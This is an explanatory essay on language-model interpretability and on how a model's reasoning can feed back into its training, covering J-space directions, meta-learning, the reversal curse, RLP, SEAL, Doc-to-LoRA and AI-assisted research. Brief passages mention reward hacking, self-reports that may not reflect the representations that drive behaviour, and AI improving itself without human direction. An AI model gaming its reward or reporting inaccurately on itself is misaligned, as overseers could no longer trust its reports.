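Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a network's activity that its reports draw on. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations h at one position affects the final layer's activations there and at later positions. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

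J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying J by the network's final scoring matrix gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to write "soccer" at some point, even if it isn't about to do so. The researchers call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the soccer direction was active before the model wrote "Soccer". When they swapped it for the rugby direction, the model wrote "Rugby". They also split the activity that represents a concept into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

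The researchers defined these directions by their effect on words, so some link with the model's reports is unsurprising. Their effect on reasoning is more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and the direction for "spider" was active although the word appeared nowhere in the text. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

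Other computations don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to how we can describe an image that comes to mind but not the circuits that adjust our posture.

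With the Spanish passage, the model's answer and its writing relied on different representations of the same fact. These representations normally agree, so the model's self-report is accurate. But the self-report isn't based on the representation that controls the writing, so if the two ever disagreed, we couldn't tell from the report.

The line-breaking task shows a similar split. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, no number for the width appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". When they swapped the forties for the sixties, the model answered "65", but the same swap did not affect where it broke lines.

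This may also help explain the addition case. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found the intermediate results 21 and 42 in the J-space of Claude Opus 4.5, so a model might be able to report them. The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" could operate outside the J-space, in which case the model would have to base its account of the method on something else, such as the explanations people write. We could test this by suppressing the last-digit features until the network has to add another way, then asking again how it got the answer.

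## Can the training process use the reasoning it has produced?

A student who notices that she keeps making the same kind of mistake can change how she studies. Plain pretraining has no such step, because gradient descent applies the same rule to every document. The reasoning a network has learned can still affect later training in four ways. First, what the network already knows can change the effect of an update. Second, training can reward the network for writing thoughts that help it predict. Third, a model can write its own training data, or a network can produce the weight changes directly. Fourth, AI systems can do research on how to train the next model.

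In each case, we can ask who set up the loop and whether it involves higher-order reasoning. A training process involves higher-order reasoning if it changes the updates based on judgements about the model's learning.

### How existing knowledge changes an update

The rule of gradient descent stays the same throughout training, but the gradient depends on the current weights. Suppose we take a small step of size η to reduce the loss on a document d. The loss on another text q then changes by about

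ΔL_q ≈ −η ∇L_d · ∇L_q

In a network with only two weights, suppose the gradient for a statement is (3, 4) and the gradient for a question about it is (4, 3). Their dot product is 24, so a training step on the statement with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on the question by about 0.24. If the question's gradient is (−4, 3) instead, the dot product is zero, and the network learns the statement without getting better at the question. Earlier training can make either case more likely by changing the weights.

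*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model could come to learn more from some sources than from others. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random aliases. They then trained Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about the aliases and on definitions that linked aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers to the questions, while those with the other never did. For example, a mismatched definition might identify "abc" as Socrates although the answers placed abc in the UK.

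In a second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions about them. It learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well. But it later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small for questions like those in training and larger when the researchers just asked for the person's name. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned.

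The formula above suggests how this could happen. Before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag already agreed better with the gradients of the matching questions. The effect was stronger in larger models. It weakened when each update averaged over more examples, and almost disappeared when each update used essentially all the data. This fits a theory that the noise in small batches favours weights at which different gradients agree. But larger batches also made the model worse at the task overall, so the comparison doesn't show whether the theory is right.

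The model might instead remember each alias's tag and ignore the unreliable definitions when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, but it could not identify the tag from the model's activations during a question. The difference therefore probably arose during the update, not during the answer.

The researchers also report a result they can't explain. When they asked for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They used only artificial data, and nobody has shown how much this effect matters in pretraining a large model.

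The researchers arranged the data so that this loop could appear, but nobody designed the loop itself. The model learned less from a source that had been wrong, as a careful reader would. But a difference in gradients is enough to produce this behaviour, and we have no evidence that the network judged its own learning. There is separate evidence that a model's written reasoning about its training can alter what the training changes, because it affects which answers the model gives.

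### Conclusions that no document states

To use the definitions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had to connect facts from separate documents, neither of which was in the prompt. Doing this without writing any steps is called out-of-context reasoning. *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk from the time of GPT-4, describes two ways it could work. Suppose one training document states that A implies B, and another states A. When asked about B, the model could retrieve both facts and combine them during the forward pass. Or training could already have combined them, so the model only has to retrieve B.

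The training process itself has drawn a conclusion only in the second case. Questions that require long chains of premises could help tell the cases apart. A network is very unlikely to retrieve a hundred premises in order within one pass, so a model that answered such a question immediately would probably have combined many of them in training.

The models discussed in the talk were far from this. In one experiment, the training text said that a fictional company called Latent AI had made the chatbot Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers tested whether the model would answer in German when asked to give Latent AI's response. Training on the plain facts failed completely. When the researchers added 300 paraphrases, the models did nearly as well on tasks that needed only one fact as they did with the information in the prompt. They did much worse on tasks that required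 combining two facts.

In another experiment, GPT-4 had to pick immediately which of two famous people was born first. It could recall the birth years, but it picked correctly 71% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and barely more often than chance for people born within the same ten-year period.

The simplest failure is the reversal curse. Models trained on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" could answer when asked who Daphne Barrington was, but not when asked who had directed *A Journey Through Time*. Models with 330 million to 175 billion parameters gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data.

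Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

P(director | film) = P(film | director) · P(director) / P(film)

A person who accepts the first statement will usually accept its reverse. But a network computes these two probabilities in separate forward passes, and the loss on the sentence includes only the probability of the film given the director. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the network for making predictions that are inconsistent with each other.

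*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation. In its controlled experiments, the failures came from word order, not from an inability to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions almost equal. Word order also mattered in experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who generally found implicit meta-learning only when the person's name came last in the definition.

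However, the test has to use the right inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping two names doesn't always produce a valid conclusion. If Ann is Bob's mother, then Bob is Ann's child, and a model that called Bob Ann's mother would be wrongly swapping the names without inverting the relation. The paper is about masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and so depend less on left-to-right order.

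The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse as a representative failure, and notes that the remedies it covers all show the model facts in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) instead uses training data that links each entity to itself. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this makes the reversal task equivalent to an out-of-context reasoning problem.

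It is harder to say how much the reversal curse affects the newest assistants. In the standard example, models that could name Tom Cruise's mother could not name her son when given her name. A current model may well get this right, but the example has been discussed so often that the model's training text probably states the fact in both directions. Obscure facts that appear in the training text in only one order would be a better test.

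### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

If a network doesn't combine facts well during an update, training could let it reason in writing first. Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version, STaR, in 2022. The model writes out reasoning for questions with known answers. The program keeps the reasoning that led to right answers, trains the model on it, and repeats. A later method, Quiet-STaR, applied the idea to ordinary text. The model writes a thought before predicting what comes next, and training favours thoughts that improve the prediction. This needs no answer key because the predictions can be checked against the text.

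*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a reward for such thoughts. The model writes several chains of thought for the same passage, each ending in a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at one of the continuation's token boundaries, and 0 otherwise.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced this all-or-nothing reward with one that measures how much a thought helps. They mostly worked at Nvidia. If c is the thought and x is the token that really comes next, the reward is

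r(c) = log p(x | text, c) − log p̄(x | text)

Here p is the probability that the current network, which also generated the thought, assigns to the token. p̄ is the probability assigned without a thought, using a slowly changing average of the network's earlier weights.

The sentence about 17 boxes of 23 tiles is cut off just before "391". The program has the network write several thoughts without access to the answer. It then adds each thought to the text in turn and records the probability the network gives to 391. Suppose the averaged network gives 391 a probability of 5% without any thought, and the network writes the four thoughts in this table.

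| Thought | Probability of 391 | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplies correctly | 80% | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Estimates the size of the product | 10% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Repeats the sentence | 5% | 0 | −0.62 |
| Multiplies wrongly | 1% | −1.61 | −2.76 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward, multiplied by 4/3 to correct for each thought's own share in that average. Training then makes the tokens in thoughts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in other thoughts less likely, while limiting how far one update can go. The thought that repeats the sentence doesn't harm the prediction, but it becomes less likely because the other thoughts were more helpful on average. Finally, the program moves the averaged network a thousandth of the way towards the new weights.

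RLP omits the ordinary pretraining loss and updates the network only through the tokens of its own thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the averaged network lag behind because a fixed copy would become an outdated comparison, while a copy that kept up exactly would push the reward towards zero and encourage reward hacking.

This RLP experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a billion tokens of text, with one randomly chosen token per document used for the reward. The table shows the average score on a set of maths and science tests.

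| Extra training | Before post-training | After the same post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary pretraining on the same text | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

RLP requires much more computation for each token of text. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, the network may write over 32,000 tokens to learn from one. So the researchers also compared RLP on 170 million tokens with ordinary pretraining on 6 billion, which took about the same computation. RLP still scored higher, 43.4% against 38.0% on a slightly different average. RLP also worked on ordinary web pages, so it did not depend on text written to teach reasoning.

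Post-training improved the models further, but RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless say that the gains compound with post-training. The lead shrank more for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a model with 12 billion parameters. RLP raised its average score from 42.8% to 61.3%, but that 18.5-point lead fell to 2.8 points after both versions had the same post-training. The version without RLP was then slightly ahead on the science tests when the researchers averaged over sampled answers. Much of the early gain probably came from something that post-training would have added anyway, such as the habit of working through a question before answering it.

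That habit is useful only in some forms. In a separate test with the Qwen model, limiting the thoughts to 64 tokens reduced the average score to 11.5%, below the 34.2% it scored before any RLP.

The reward measures prediction, so it doesn't always favour correct reasoning. In the confused student's forum post, a thought that identifies the student's mistake and leads to 2/5 would get a higher reward than one that works out 5/6. This reward differs from the post-training rewards for correct answers and resembles the one Gandhi and colleagues used for predicting conversations. RLP could make a network better at reasoning about people as well as fractions.

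The researchers designed this loop and fixed its reward, but the network's reasoning determines much of what it learns next. A thought that works out the product leads to a different update from one that fails. The method still falls short of higher-order reasoning in the sense used here, because the program compares two probabilities and the network doesn't have to judge how it is learning. A thought might contain such a judgement, but it would earn a reward only if it helped to predict the next token.

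### Training data that a model writes for itself

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes on a text, as a person might to remember a chapter, and used the notes as training data. Their method, SEAL, has one training loop inside another.

In the inner loop, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The program then trains the model on this list. Instead of changing all the weights, it uses a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

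W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. Matrices B and A with a rank of 8 together contain only 16,000, so the program can train and test many adapters with little compute.

The outer loop trains the model to write better lists. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the program trains a separate adapter on each list. Each adapted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. For each passage, the program picks the list that improved the answers most and trains the original model to write more like it. The next table shows accuracy on questions about new passages after two rounds.

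| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own list | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and a list after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, although the model could answer the questions when the passage was in its prompt. We would expect this if an update mostly stores sentences in the form in which they appear, as the reversal curse suggests. Writing out the implications does some of the reasoning before the update.

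Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The model chose its own training settings, such as the learning rate and which rotated copies of the examples to train on. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it was trained to choose them. But the test used only eight puzzles, all known to be solvable with the best settings, and a configuration designed by people solved every one.

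The method has serious drawbacks. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 lists in a round one after another would take two to three hours. Every passage also needs questions with known answers. When the researchers made a series of updates, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that larger pretrained models forget much less, so this problem may shrink as models grow.

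SEAL as a whole system comes close to higher-order reasoning, because the results of learning from one list affect how the model writes the next. But the researchers designed the test used to judge the lists, and the model may learn to write short factual statements, which work well, without representing anything about why they work.

In SEAL, people write the instruction that tells the model what kind of notes to make. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B write these instructions as well as the notes, and choose some of the training settings. In one version, the model could see which earlier instructions had worked best and worst.

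That version peaked at 45.1%, beating a human-written instruction to list implications. The best human-written instruction, to rewrite the passage in several ways, reached 50.3%. The model's instructions also quickly became similar, so it stopped exploring. Choosing how to learn based on how earlier choices turned out is a simple case of higher-order reasoning, though people still set the update rule, the reward and the task.

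### A network that writes weight changes

A model could also take in a document without training on it at all, if another network supplied the weight changes. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built such a network. They began with context distillation, which trains a model without a document to give the same answers as it would give with the document in its prompt. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, the training minimises

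KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x))

where p′ comes from the model with the adapter. Normally, someone has to repeat this training for every document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a separate network, with 309 million parameters, on many documents at once. It reads the activations that a new document produces in the main model and writes the adapter in a single pass.

On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the main model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On questions about longer documents, it reached 85.7% by the same measure, after an update that took about 0.2 seconds. Ordinary context distillation with 25 practice questions per document took nearly eight minutes and reached 74.5%. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to score higher with hundreds or thousands of practice questions, but to take far longer. They also suspect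 that their network has learned a form of distillation biased by the assumption that later questions will always be about the document.

Their main model had only two billion parameters. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Its network reads a document of up to 4,096 tokens and writes an adapter for the model. With the adapter, the model predicts the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without it. This measures how well the model can reproduce a text when it is given the true text up to each point. The paper presents the system as a basis for further training on real tasks, but its usefulness for them has yet to be measured.

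These systems change the weights, so Byrnes's argument about models with fixed weights does not apply to them. But recalling a document is much easier than building up a new field of knowledge. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, and therefore learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better. The essay describes such cumulative learning as the weakest point of current language models. We could test for it by giving a model the chapters of an unfamiliar textbook one at a time and checking whether the adapter for chapter three makes chapter four easier to learn.

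Researchers designed the writing network and its training. The network has learned to produce useful updates, but it doesn't evaluate what the main model has understood or determine what the main model should learn next. It is therefore better described as a fast learning procedure than as higher-order reasoning.

### Ideas that pass through public text

A model's reasoning can also reach later training without anyone planning it. Suppose a chatbot finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. Some users repeat the explanation in blog posts and papers, which developers collect to train the next model. That model then learns the explanation through ordinary pretraining.

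This loop selects for explanations that people repeat. People may repeat an explanation because it is correct, but they can also repeat a convincing mistake, and the pretraining loss does not distinguish between the two. The loop is also slow, because nothing is learned from a model's explanations until its successor is trained. If the loop involves higher-order reasoning, people do most of it when they decide which explanations are worth passing on.

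### AI systems that do research on training

Developers can use a model's reasoning much more directly by having the model work on the methods that will train its successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company uses AI in its own research. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

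OpenAI chose both the goal and the definition, and its system still depends on people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the announcement's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People decide what to do, and the agents take on limited parts of it. OpenAI's chief scientist nevertheless takes the acceleration seriously. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

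Anthropic had published its own account a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's main constraint was now the time people needed to review what Claude had written. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose writing code takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project would then go only 1.8 times as fast, and even writing code instantly would only double its speed. To speed the project up further, AI would also have to shorten the other half, such as reviewing code, choosing experiments and waiting for results.

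The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considered: progress stalls, AI makes research much more efficient while people keep control of its direction, or AI systems come to improve themselves without people. Anthropic saw itself on the second path.

AI can speed up research without the improvement becoming self-sustaining. Suppose each improvement to a model helps researchers make another one half as large. An initial gain of 1 is then followed by gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total, including the initial gain, never exceeds 2. If each gain instead led to a slightly larger one, progress would keep growing without outside help. We can't determine which case we are in from the amount of code that Claude writes or the number of workdays that OpenAI hands to agents.

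Whether this work counts as higher-order reasoning depends on the task. An agent that repairs a program for loading data is doing ordinary programming, even if the data will train its successor. But an agent is reasoning about how a model learns when it examines why the model fails at long proofs, proposes a different reward and checks whether the next version does better. Its conclusions then change the training updates. It would be useful to know how much of the companies' AI-assisted research is of this kind, and how often the agent rather than a person had the idea.
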